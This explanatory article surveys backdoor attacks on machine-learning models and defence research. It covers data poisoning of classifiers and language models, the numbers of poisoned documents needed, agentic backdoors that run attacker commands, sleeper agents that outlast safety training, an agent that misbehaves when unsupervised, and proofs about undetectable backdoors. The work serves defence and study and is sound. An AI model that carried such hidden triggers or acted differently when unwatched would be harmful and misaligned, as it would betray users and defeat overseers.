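# Backdoor attacks on machine-learning models and what defence competitions have shown

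## What a backdoor is and how defences are scored

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour, planted by an attacker, that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On other inputs the model works as its users expect. When the trigger is present, the model does what the attacker wants. For example, an image classifier gives a wrong answer the attacker chose, or a coding assistant that normally writes sound code writes code with a security hole. Many researchers call backdoors "trojans". The field grew quickly after *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described some of the first attacks, and it now has contests in which outside organisers, rather than a defence's inventors, choose the models it is tested on.

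Backdoors can be hard to find because nobody writes a model's rules by hand. A model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model's outputs on a set of examples match the supplied answers. A backdoor is usually stored in the same numbers as everything else the model has learned, so a reviewer has no suspicious line of code to find.

### A road-sign classifier with a secret

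Suppose an attacker wants a classifier that names road signs in photographs to read any sign bearing a small black-and-white sticker as "speed limit 80" (all the numbers here are invented). That wrong answer is called the target label. The attacker slips some photographs of stickered signs into the training set, each labelled "speed limit 80". Tampering with training examples to plant a behaviour is called data poisoning. The sticker predicts the label very well in the poisoned data, so the model learns it as it would any other useful cue.

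The buyer tests the finished model on 10,000 ordinary photographs. Someone who knows the secret then adds the sticker to 1,000 photographs of signs other than the 80 limit. An honestly trained model goes through the same two tests for comparison.

| | Honest model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs named correctly | 9,710 of 10,000 | 9,700 of 10,000 |
| Stickered photographs read as "speed limit 80" | 5 of 1,000 | 960 of 1,000 |

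The top row shows clean accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs that the model handles correctly. The two models score 97.1% and 97.0%, and two training runs without a backdoor could easily differ by that much. The bottom row shows the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended. Here the models score 0.5% and 96%.

Ordinary testing produces only the top row. Gu and colleagues describe an acceptance rule under which the buyer keeps the model if its accuracy on a private set of test examples reaches an agreed minimum. The attacker never sees those examples but doesn't need to, because a backdoored model passes as long as it does the advertised job well and the test set contains few or no triggers. One stickered photograph among the 10,000 would lower the model's accuracy score by a hundredth of a percentage point.

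A buyer would struggle to find the trigger by testing every possible sticker. Suppose the photographs measure 32 by 32 pixels and the sticker fills a square of 5 by 5, each pixel black or white. That makes 2²⁵ patterns, about 34 million, in 784 possible positions, or some 26 billion combinations, without counting other colours, sizes or shapes. The count overstates the difficulty somewhat, because backdoored models tend to respond to near misses as well, and because a defender who has the weights can search by optimisation rather than guess (trigger inversion). But the buyer also doesn't know that the trigger is a sticker. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), from the research agency of the US intelligence services, gives the example of a model that sorts soldiers from civilians and treats anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. The only firm constraint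 it describes is that the trigger must be rare, because users would become suspicious if it kept turning up in normal use.

Attackers can also limit a backdoor to certain kinds of input. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) describes a version of the road-sign case in which the sticker affects only stop signs. A tester who put the sticker on every sign in the set except the stop signs would see nothing wrong.

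### Stickers that fool an honest model

A sticker can also defeat a classifier that nobody has tampered with. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) reports that black and white stickers on a real stop sign made a standard road-sign classifier give the attackers' chosen misreading in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving vehicle. Such inputs are called adversarial examples. An attacker alters the input, usually by optimising against a finished model, to exploit errors that the model learned without any tampering. Gu and colleagues called them "bugs in non-malicious models".

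With an adversarial example, the model already exists and the attacker has to find a pattern that happens to work on it. With a backdoor, the attacker picks the pattern first and then gets the model to respond to it, so the pattern can be as inconspicuous as a yellow Post-it note. But the attacker must control both the training data, to corrupt the model, and the test data, to show it the trigger. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that backdoor poisoning is the only attack in the literature that requires control of both.

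The distinction is much harder for a defender to draw. Suppose a scan finds a small patch that makes nearly every sign read as "speed limit 80". The patch may be a planted trigger or an adversarial pattern that the scan discovered, or the model may just be bad at 80 signs. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of IARPA's multi-year TrojAI testing programme, describes such false alarms as a major issue throughout. The organisers responded by building test models that were as accurate, and as resistant to adversarial examples, as they could reasonably manage. This made the experiment cleaner, but it also meant that the test models had fewer accidental faults than a model downloaded from the internet might have.

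### Who could plant one, and what the defender has to work with

A data supplier has the least power of the plausible attackers. *Activation Clustering* counts malicious curators, crowdworkers and any compromised data source as suppliers. Such an attacker can alter some fraction of the training examples, including their labels, but cannot change the training process or the finished model. The defender has the advantage of being able to inspect the dataset that contains the poisoned examples.

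That advantage disappears when a company sends its data and training procedure to an outside provider. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) points out that a malicious provider can use as much poisoned data as it likes, since it never has to show anyone the altered dataset, and can also change the training process to make the backdoor stealthier. Defences that look for poisoned examples can't be used without that dataset.

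A publisher of downloadable models has the same freedom and a wider reach, because many people build on a single upload. *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a study of AI agents, includes this attacker to cover the risk that a backdoor in a base model survives the buyer's further training on clean data. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) counted over 9,000 candidates for inspection on the sharing site Hugging Face, all models whose names indicate that someone has altered them to stop refusing requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have had millions of downloads. Every one differs from its original by design, so a difference in the weights doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor.

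Insiders already hold the credentials that an outsider would have to steal. Reese and colleagues cite press reports that an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sabotaged model training by manipulating code. No trigger was reported in that case or in any other real incident they describe. As of January 2026 they knew of no hidden triggers in the wild, and trying TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories had revealed no coordinated attack. This is only mildly reassuring, because the detectors miss some backdoors. Without known real cases to study, the evidence on defences comes almost entirely from backdoors that researchers planted.

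Defenders' access to data and models varies just as much, and it often determines whether they can use a method at all. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, found that nearly 60% of the defences work on a model after training and 33% work during training. *Follow My Eyes* (2026) says that a defender working after training normally has the suspect model and a small set of trusted clean data, but doesn't have the original training data or know what the trigger is or does.

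Some defenders have less to work with. In *DeBackdoor* (2025), the defender has a few clean samples and can only feed the model inputs and read its outputs, but still starts with a few generic templates for what triggers look like. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) assumes that the defender doesn't know the trigger but does know the kind of harm the attacker wants, such as getting a language model to drop its safety rules.

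Two further resources help defenders a great deal. The first is a copy of the model from before anyone could have tampered with it. TrojAI's organisers found that backdoored models were significantly easier to detect when they had all been made by further training a single public model, because a detector could examine only the change in the weights. The organisers therefore trained models from scratch where they could. The second resource is a collection of reference models labelled as clean or backdoored. A defender can use it to train a second classifier, called a meta-network, that takes whole models as inputs. NIST notes that building the collection can mean training thousands of models. That is feasible for small image classifiers but not for a large language model.

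### Five different jobs

"Defending against backdoors" covers several tasks, and a method that works for one may be useless for another. In the road-sign case, the tasks are as follows.

| Task | Correct result for the road-sign model | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the model is backdoored | "Yes" | AUROC over many models |
| Name the target label | "Speed limit 80" | Share of models with the right label |
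| Reconstruct the trigger | The sticker's pattern, size and place | Overlap with the true trigger |
| Reject triggered inputs | Refuse stickered photographs, accept the rest | Triggered inputs caught, clean inputs wrongly refused |
| Remove the behaviour | A model that reads stickered signs correctly | Attack success rate and clean accuracy afterwards |

One team's results show how much scores on the first three can differ. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports on a 2022 contest in which a team named HRI reached an AUROC of 99.5% at telling backdoored image classifiers from clean ones. HRI also named the target label correctly for 98.6% of models, but it scored only 28.4% at marking where the trigger patch lay, which still won that part of the contest. These percentages are on different scales, and each task had its own set of models. The last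 figure is intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and true patches divided by the total area they cover. A patch of the right size, shifted sideways by half its width, would score 33%, so HRI's method tended to find roughly where the trigger was.

Finding the trigger isn't enough to remove the backdoor either. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found that a repair can make the original trigger harmless while other inputs can still activate the backdoor.

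A defender who doubts the detectors might prefer to skip detection and repair every model as if it had a backdoor. Reese and colleagues note that detection can always miss a backdoor, but repair always reduces accuracy on clean inputs somewhat, with no benefit if the model had no backdoor, and does not guarantee that the backdoor behaviour is gone.

### Reading the scores

Attack success rate and clean accuracy are informative only together. A "repaired" road-sign model that answered "stop" to every photograph would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless. *SoK*, by Abad and colleagues, reviewed the literature and found that at AI conferences about 65% of defences were reported with an attack success rate and about 48% with clean accuracy. At security conferences, the figures were about 80% and 39%. Most of the papers also did not report how the defence affects a model without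 a backdoor.

The count of triggered inputs should exclude photographs that really do show an 80 limit, because the model would give them the target label even without the trigger.

Detection needs another measure because most detectors return a suspicion score rather than a yes or no, and someone has to choose the cut-off. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly picked backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly picked clean one. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

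Suppose a detector gives three clean models scores of 0.10, 0.35 and 0.60, and three backdoored models scores of 0.40, 0.75 and 0.90. There are 3 × 3 = 9 ways to pair a backdoored model with a clean one. The backdoored models at 0.75 and 0.90 each outscore all three clean models, and the one at 0.40 outscores two. The backdoored model therefore scores higher in 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 of the 9 pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 89%. (A tied pair would count as half.) No cut-off separates these six models without a mistake. A cut-off of 0.5, for example, flags the clean model at 0.60 and misses the backdoored one at 0.40.

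AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all six scores by ten would leave it at 89%, even though every model would then be rated as probably clean. TrojAI's organisers came to want this property. They first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which treats each score as a probability and penalises confident errors heavily. On a clean model, a score of 0.9 receives a penalty of 2.3 and a score of 0.999 receives 6.9, though both are the same wrong verdict. According to Reese and colleagues, teams spent significant time adjusting their probabilities and learned to clip the extreme ones, which did not help them find backdoors. The programme then switched to AUROC.

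AUROC takes no account of how common backdoors are, which matters outside contests. Roughly half of TrojAI's 19,264 models contained one, as did half of those in the 2022 detection contest. Suppose a public repository holds 10,000 models, of which 10 are backdoored. A detector that, at its chosen cut-off, catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones would flag 9 backdoored models and about 500 clean ones. Its AUROC would look excellent, but fewer than 2% of the models it flagged would be backdoored.

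## Experiments that plant backdoors

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model through its training data, its training process, its finished weights or its architecture (the layers and how they connect). Researchers have published working examples of all four methods, which differ mainly in how much access the attacker needs.

### Routes into a model

Poisoning the training data requires the least access, and Reese and colleagues report that it is the most common method in the attack literature. The poison can enter at any stage where a model learns from examples. For a language model, these stages include pretraining, when it learns to predict large amounts of text, fine-tuning, when a developer trains it further on a smaller, chosen set, and training on the human ratings that developers use to steer a chatbot's behaviour. Poisoned examples can look normal, as in "clean-label" attacks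 on image classifiers, where no single poisoned picture would make a reviewer suspicious.

An attacker who runs the training can do more than tamper with the data, and Gu and colleagues even allowed their attacker to set the weights by hand. Researchers have proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that attackers this powerful can plant some backdoors that no practical test can detect.

An attacker who gets hold of a finished model can alter its weights without seeing the original training data. Reese and colleagues describe one such attack from shortly after BadNets. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) cites later versions for language models, including direct edits to the weights and backdoors in small downloadable add-ons.

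A backdoor can be built into a model's architecture. Gu and colleagues imagined adding a second network that would detect the trigger and override the original network's output. A buyer who had specified the architecture would notice the extra parts, so Gu and colleagues instead showed that the original network could do both jobs with the right weights. Later attackers returned to changing the architecture, but hid the malicious behaviour in components that every network has, such as the simple functions applied between layers. Retraining leaves these components in place because it changes only the weights.

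### BadNets and the blended attack

Gu and colleagues started with handwritten digits and a standard network that read 99.5% of them correctly. One of their triggers was a single bright pixel in a corner that is otherwise always dark. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. At most 0.09% of triggered images failed to get the target label, and the error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

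Road signs were a harder test because they appear at many sizes and angles. The dataset held 8,612 images of American signs, classed as stop, speed limit or warning. Each trigger was a picture about the size of a Post-it note, placed on the lower part of the sign. The backdoored model was meant to classify a stop sign bearing the trigger as a speed-limit sign.

| Trigger | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs |
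|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest model) | – | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

The overall accuracies would probably satisfy a buyer. But the last column shows that the model with the bomb trigger had become 12 points worse at recognising genuine speed-limit signs, and a buyer who knew how a clean model scores on each class would have had reason to be suspicious.

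Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and their backdoored model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A test on one sign shows only that the trigger can work outside a digital image. They then retrained a backdoored model on clean Swedish signs, as someone adapting a downloaded model might. The retrained model classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs correctly and 61.6% of those with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a model without a backdoor retrained in the same way. The backdoor remained, but it was much weaker. Editing the weights by hand before retraining made the trigger more damaging, but also somewhat reduced accuracy on clean signs.

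The attacker in BadNets ran the whole training process. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed a weaker attacker, who could only add some pictures to the training set and knew neither the model nor the rest of the data. The model's task was to recognise 1,283 people in about 600,000 video frames. In the "blended" attack, the trigger is a pattern mixed faintly into the whole picture, like a watermark. With 115 poisoned pictures and a pattern of random noise, the attack success rate reached 97.43%. Accuracy on clean pictures was 97.82%, compared with 97.83% for a model trained without poison.

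That success rate depended on showing the pattern more strongly at test time than in the poisoned pictures. At the fainter strength it was about 54%. The choice of trigger also mattered. In a variant that used glasses as the trigger, 57 poisoned pictures gave a success rate above 90% with purple sunglasses but 7.25% with large black-framed glasses.

The 115 poisoned pictures were a tiny share of the dataset, but they would have been conspicuous to anyone who looked through the pictures filed under the target's name. The average person in the dataset had fewer than 500 pictures, so the poison would make up about a fifth of a typical target's pictures, and it showed other people's faces. Chen and colleagues point out that counting pictures per person would not expose the attack, because the counts were already very uneven. They also tried a simple statistical filter on two of their other attacks.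 It removed the most unusual 5% of the training set but caught none of the poison. They did not test whether a person looking through the pictures would notice the attack.

### What has changed since 2017

Triggers can now be ordinary content already in the input. Reese and colleagues describe image backdoors that respond to things such as a red car, so the attacker never edits a picture. The planted behaviour has changed even more, from wrong labels, which are all a backdoored classifier can produce, to language models that drop their safety rules or write insecure code and agents (models that use tools and run commands) that take harmful actions. In one proof of concept, the agent misbehaved only when it inferred that nobody was supervising it. Some planted behaviours, known as "sleeper agents", have also outlasted the safety training meant to remove them.

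The training data has changed as well. Gu and colleagues worked with a few thousand labelled photographs, which a small team could check in a few days. Language models learn from billions of words from the public web, where anyone can publish, so it matters how much of this text an attacker would have to supply.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Earlier studies of pretraining usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. On this assumption, larger models should be harder to attack because they train on more text. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so an attacker would need 260 million tokens of poison to reach 0.1%.

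Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

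The planted behaviour was harmless: the model was supposed to produce gibberish when the trigger phrase appeared. The researchers chose this partly because they could measure it right after pretraining, whereas a behaviour like writing insecure code usually shows up only after further training. They scored the output by its perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack.

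The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but 100 documents were not enough at any size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, a roughly 22-fold drop with no clear loss of effect. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models train on more clean text but also learn more from each example, and that these two effects may roughly cancel out.

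The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in agents, reports the same result from 161 fine-tuning runs on a smaller model. It also reports that when the number of poisoned examples was close to the minimum needed, the random seed determined whether the model learned the backdoor.

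Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that, in small models, poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a hidden backdoor once someone adds clean, contrasting data. A developer who tests a suspicious dataset by itself may therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

Anthropic says in its summary that it is unclear whether the 250-document result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The planted behaviour was producing gibberish, which is about the simplest an attacker could choose. The pretraining experiments also stopped before the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a side experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

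Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a harmful behaviour planted during pretraining survives later training. They poisoned only the pretraining text of models with up to 4 billion parameters, to make the models run an attacker's command on the user's machine when given a trigger. They then used clean data to turn the models into command-line agents. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the behaviour survived all the later training. In the largest model, the attack success rate was 92.7% with one type of trigger and 10.5% with another, counting an attack on a prompt as successful if any of 32 attempts produced the command. On ordinary prompts the command almost never appeared, and scores on standard benchmarks were about the same as for an unpoisoned model.

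But 0.1% of that text was about half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, using the weaker type of trigger, the success rate fell from 20% to 1.4% in single training runs. Even 2,500 is ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study. So the claim that 250 documents are enough to backdoor a language model is true of one easy behaviour, and a harder one may need far more. At a fixed share of poison, however, the success rate rose steeply with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% with the stronger trigger, and nobody has published the same experiment on a model anywhere near the size of today's largest.

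### What has turned up outside the laboratory

Poisoning a public dataset can be cheap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million web images, for about $60. That would be around 40,000 images, hundreds of times as many as Chen and colleagues used.

Reports of backdoored models "in the wild" often describe something else, such as a demonstration by researchers. In the best-known demonstration, PoisonGPT, researchers altered a model to spread falsehoods and uploaded it to a public hub under a lookalike name to pass it off as the original. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, an article by a security vendor, cites this as proof that the threat has "already happened in the wild", although the researchers uploaded the model to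 make a point.

Other reports concern ordinary malware packaged with a model. Some model file formats can carry program code that runs as soon as someone loads the file. Ars Technica's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024) reports that the security firm JFrog found roughly 100 uploads that performed hidden actions on the user's machine, most of them apparently harmless proofs of concept. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes other model files, found by the firm ReversingLabs, that opened a connection through which an outsider could control the computer. These attacks are real and some are malicious, but they don't depend on what the model has learned. A malware scanner is the right tool for finding the code, and a detector that examines only the model's behaviour would miss it.

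Spammers have come closer to a real poisoning attack. Reese and colleagues cite attempts to shift Gmail's spam filter gradually by feeding it misleading examples. The spammers wanted to make the filter worse at recognising spam in general, and they used no hidden trigger.

In January 2026, Reese and colleagues knew of no confirmed case of a malicious backdoor in a deployed model's learned behaviour. This is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because victims of a good backdoor have no reason to look for it and few people check the models they download. In 2017, Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of ready-trained models. One well-liked model did not match its published checksum, a digital fingerprint used to detect changes to a file. The likely cause was an innocent update, but none of the 24 comments on the model's page mentioned the mismatch.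 Another 22 entries listed no checksum.

### How hard it would be against a careful developer

Researchers have planted backdoors in digit readers, face recognisers, chatbots and agents, usually with little loss of accuracy on clean inputs. These experiments show that backdoors are feasible, but they can't show how common backdoors are, because the researchers decide how many models to poison.

These experiments also provide little evidence of how hard the attack would be against a developer trying to stop it. Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training text without screening. Anthropic argues that a real attacker's main difficulty is getting material into the dataset at all, and that the exact number of documents matters less. It also notes that the defender can inspect both the data and the finished model after the attacker has committed to a poison.

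Hu and colleagues are less optimistic, arguing that a filter would have to catch nearly every poisoned document because so few are needed, and that poison written as ordinary prose is hard to detect. Their results show that developers can't rely on later training on clean data to remove a backdoor. Their argument about filters is also plausible, but they added the poison to a corpus that had already been through its quality filters, so their success rates don't account for poisoned documents that a filter might have rejected.

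## What proofs say about detection

A buyer who never saw the training data has to look for a backdoor in the finished model. Since 2022, cryptographers have proved that no practical test can find the backdoor in some models. Other theorems show that the defender can succeed if the attacker has less power or the defender takes on an easier task than detection. All these results depend on exact conditions, which real models may not meet.

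### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines an undetectable backdoor by comparing an honest training procedure with one that produces a classifier together with a secret key. Whoever holds the key can change any input slightly to flip the classifier's answer. In the paper's example, a bank outsources the training of a loan classifier. A dishonest trainer could then tell applicants, for a fee, which last digits to use in the requested amount to get the loan approved.

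The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing at which procedure produced a given model. Every practical detector would then have an AUROC of about 50%. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A test that tried every possible key might succeed, but it would take too long to be practical. Like most modern cryptography, the proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. Nobody has proved these assumptions, but a detector that reliably caught such a backdoor would also provide a way to solve a problem that cryptographers have so far failed to solve.

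### Queries and weights

Goldwasser and colleagues proved one result about defenders who can only query the model and another about defenders who can read its weights. The first applies to every classifier and relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model misbehaves only on inputs that carry a valid signature, so finding a trigger is as hard as forging a signature. Seeing other people's triggered inputs doesn't help, because a signature on one message isn't valid for another.

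This theorem changes little for customers who use a model only over the internet, because the company running the model could get the same effect by placing a few lines of ordinary code in front of it.

A defender who has the weights is much better off. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out that the signature check sits openly in the weights, where an inspector can easily discover it. The inspector would still find it practically impossible to reconstruct a working trigger.

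The second result holds even against a defender who sees all the weights and the training data, but only for networks with a single hidden layer whose incoming weights are random numbers that training never changes. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, hiding a pattern in them that is, under the assumptions, infeasible to detect without the key.

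*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that this proof needs honest weights to follow a known random distribution, which the weights of an ordinary trained model don't, and that nobody had tested the construction on a real architecture. For one version of the construction, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that an outsider without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the key provides, so the backdoor, though undetectable, gives its owner no advantage.

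Bogdanov and colleagues extend the theory to deep networks and give the key holder a real advantage. Their first layer is again random and fixed, and it must compress the input. The later layers can be trained freely as long as they don't stretch or shrink distances too much. Even a detector with unlimited computing power could do only slightly better than guessing, and its advantage shrinks with more compression. The key is a pattern that, added to any input, produces a different input that the model treats as nearly identical to the original. An attacker could use this to cause false matches, but this differs from the road-sign attack, in which the attacker chooses which wrong label the model gives.

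Large language models don't normally have a first layer of this kind. Other constructions apply to language models by using obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still runs but nobody can work out how. Bogdanov and colleagues describe these constructions as far from practical, and even the models without a backdoor must contain scrambled circuits. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* describes another method, which builds cryptography into a language model's weights. Defenders who have the weights still can't trigger the hidden behaviour, but the method doesn't fully hide the backdoor's presence. None of this work gives an attacker a practical way to put a provably undetectable backdoor into a large language model whose weights the defender can inspect.

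### Catching the trigger in use

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognise the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an original model and the distribution that inputs come from.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution to be the trigger.
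3. The attacker builds a backdoored model that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on almost all other inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original model with a random input, or the backdoored model with the trigger, and must decide which.

Detection depends on the trigger being random. If the attacker could choose the trigger in advance, they could design two models that differ only on that input, with nothing to show which is the original and which is the altered copy. No defender could then do better than guess.

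If the trigger is random, the defender can check a suspicious input by labelling a batch of random inputs with the suspect model, training a fresh model on the batch, and running the fresh model on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times with new batches and rejects the input if most of the fresh models give a different output from the suspect model. This works because the backdoor affects so few inputs that most batches contain none of them, and most of the fresh models therefore learn only the normal behaviour.

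Whether reliable defence is possible depends on how few inputs the backdoor affects and how flexible the models are. The standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs to which models of that kind can give every possible combination of yes-or-no labels. Christiano and colleagues prove that reliable defence is possible if the backdoor affects a share of inputs much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. If it affects a much larger share, no strategy is guaranteed to beat guessing. For a VC dimension of 100 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the defence in their proof uses batches of about 200,000 inputs, and with enough votes the defender is wrong at most about 0.15% of the time.

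The guarantee is much weaker for large networks because the VC dimension grows with the number of weights. For a model with billions of weights, the guarantee covers only backdoors that affect fewer than one input in billions. The general strategy also takes exponential time, though it becomes efficient in theory when there is an efficient algorithm for learning the relevant class of models.

Defence sometimes takes far less computation than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches an answer, and a random input has one chance in 2³⁰, about a billion, of reaching a particular answer 30 questions down. In a tree with 1,000 possible answers, fewer than one random input in a million therefore gets that deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to involve a deep answer, so the defender can count the questions and reject any input that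 needed too many.

The class of all circuits of manageable size is at the other extreme, and it is broad enough to include obfuscated programs. Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can hold every efficient detector to roughly chance accuracy on this class. They leave the question open for shallow circuits, which are much simpler. They also note that a defender who had the secret used to build the model could easily spot the trigger in their construction, so records of how a model was made could be more useful to a defender than the model alone.

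### Removing what nobody can find

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, defend against backdoors without trying to detect them. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

Suppose a model predicts house prices, the true price is close to a linear function of a house's features, and an attacker has corrupted the prediction for one house. The defender can estimate that house's price without querying the model about it. They pick two random houses whose features lie on a straight line with it, get the model's predictions for those two, and extrapolate. Repeating this and taking the median gives a price that the attacker can barely influence. This works if the model is accurate on most houses, which the defender can check, because the attacker can't know which houses the defender will pick.

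The method needs no new training data, but extrapolation magnifies errors. With 100 features, the basic version works only if the model's error on most houses is at most 1/2,000 of the error the defender will finally accept. The inputs must also be spread evenly over a known region. Goldwasser and colleagues have versions for polynomials and for some yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees, but nobody has shown that recognising road signs or answering questions has the structure these methods need. For data with no structure, they prove that such a repair is about as hard as learning from scratch. They call their evidence preliminary, which seems right, but it does show that "undetectable" and "unremovable" are different properties. Practical removal methods still need their own tests.

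### What poisoned labels can't hide

The weights-visible constructions require an attacker who controls the model's random numbers or its weights, and a data supplier controls neither. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this lack of control matters when information about the trigger reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples.

If the trigger is a rule, such as "the text is in a certain style", and training on poisoned examples makes the model follow the rule on new inputs, then that training is a way to learn the rule from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and get a working copy of the rule. If no efficient method can learn a rule, the attacker can't teach it to the model either.

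Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was large enough. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attackers' models told new triggers from non-triggers with 86–94% accuracy, and defenders given the same number of labelled examples reached 85–93%. A hard rule used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The attackers' models learned to separate most of their training examples under this rule, but on new lists both sides were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing.

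The defender needs representative examples of triggers, but a defender facing an unknown backdoor usually has none. Kaneko tried to obtain them by trigger inversion, for triggers that required several phrases to appear together. With up to two phrases, the defender needed no extra examples, and with three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many. With ten, most runs failed. The theorem also concerns reconstructing the rule, so it doesn't guarantee that a defender will notice the backdoor.

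### Is detection hopeless?

Detectors can find some backdoors, but no detector works on every classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues concluded this in 2022 under standard cryptographic assumptions, though their wording, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", is too broad if it means that detectors never work. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same conclusion without cryptography, even when the detector is given the training data and the exact distribution of clean data.

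Suppose clean examples come evenly from an enormous collection, and the attacker draws the poison from a secret 1% of it, so every poisoned example could also appear in clean data. Without information about which 1% the attacker uses, a detector can only check for suspicious repeats, and in a large enough collection there won't be any. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, the bound proved by Pichler and colleagues implies that a detector with a 5% error rate against every such attacker would need more than 10¹¹⁷ training examples.

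But Pichler and colleagues' definition of a backdoor requires only that some of the training data came from a different source. The resulting model doesn't have to misbehave, and it might well learn nothing useful to the attacker from poisoned data this ordinary. They also say that detection can work in specific scenarios, as long as the detector makes some assumption about the attacker.

Factoring whole numbers has the same gap between worst and typical cases. Finding a factor is usually trivial, since half of all whole numbers are even, but no known practical method can factor the product of two well-chosen large primes. Many published backdoors are closer to the easy cases. For instance, the bomb trigger in BadNets left the model clearly worse at recognising genuine speed-limit signs, and no theorem rules out checking for that drop in accuracy.

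The comparison also shows why success on simple backdoors is only limited reassurance. People choose the numbers used in cryptography to be hard to factor, and an attacker can likewise choose a backdoor that is hard to detect. A detector that catches every sticker in a test set may still miss such a backdoor. Experiments, including a contest track devoted to hard-to-detect backdoors, can test how well a detector does against an attacker who tries to evade it without going as far as cryptography.

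A buyer who needs a guarantee against an untrusted trainer would have to check the training as well as the model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the trainer could prove mathematically that it ran the agreed procedure, using random numbers that the buyer supplies or can verify. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The proof also helps only buyers who know what procedure to ask for, and many buyers hire a trainer because they lack that knowledge.

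## Detection methods in their authors' own tests

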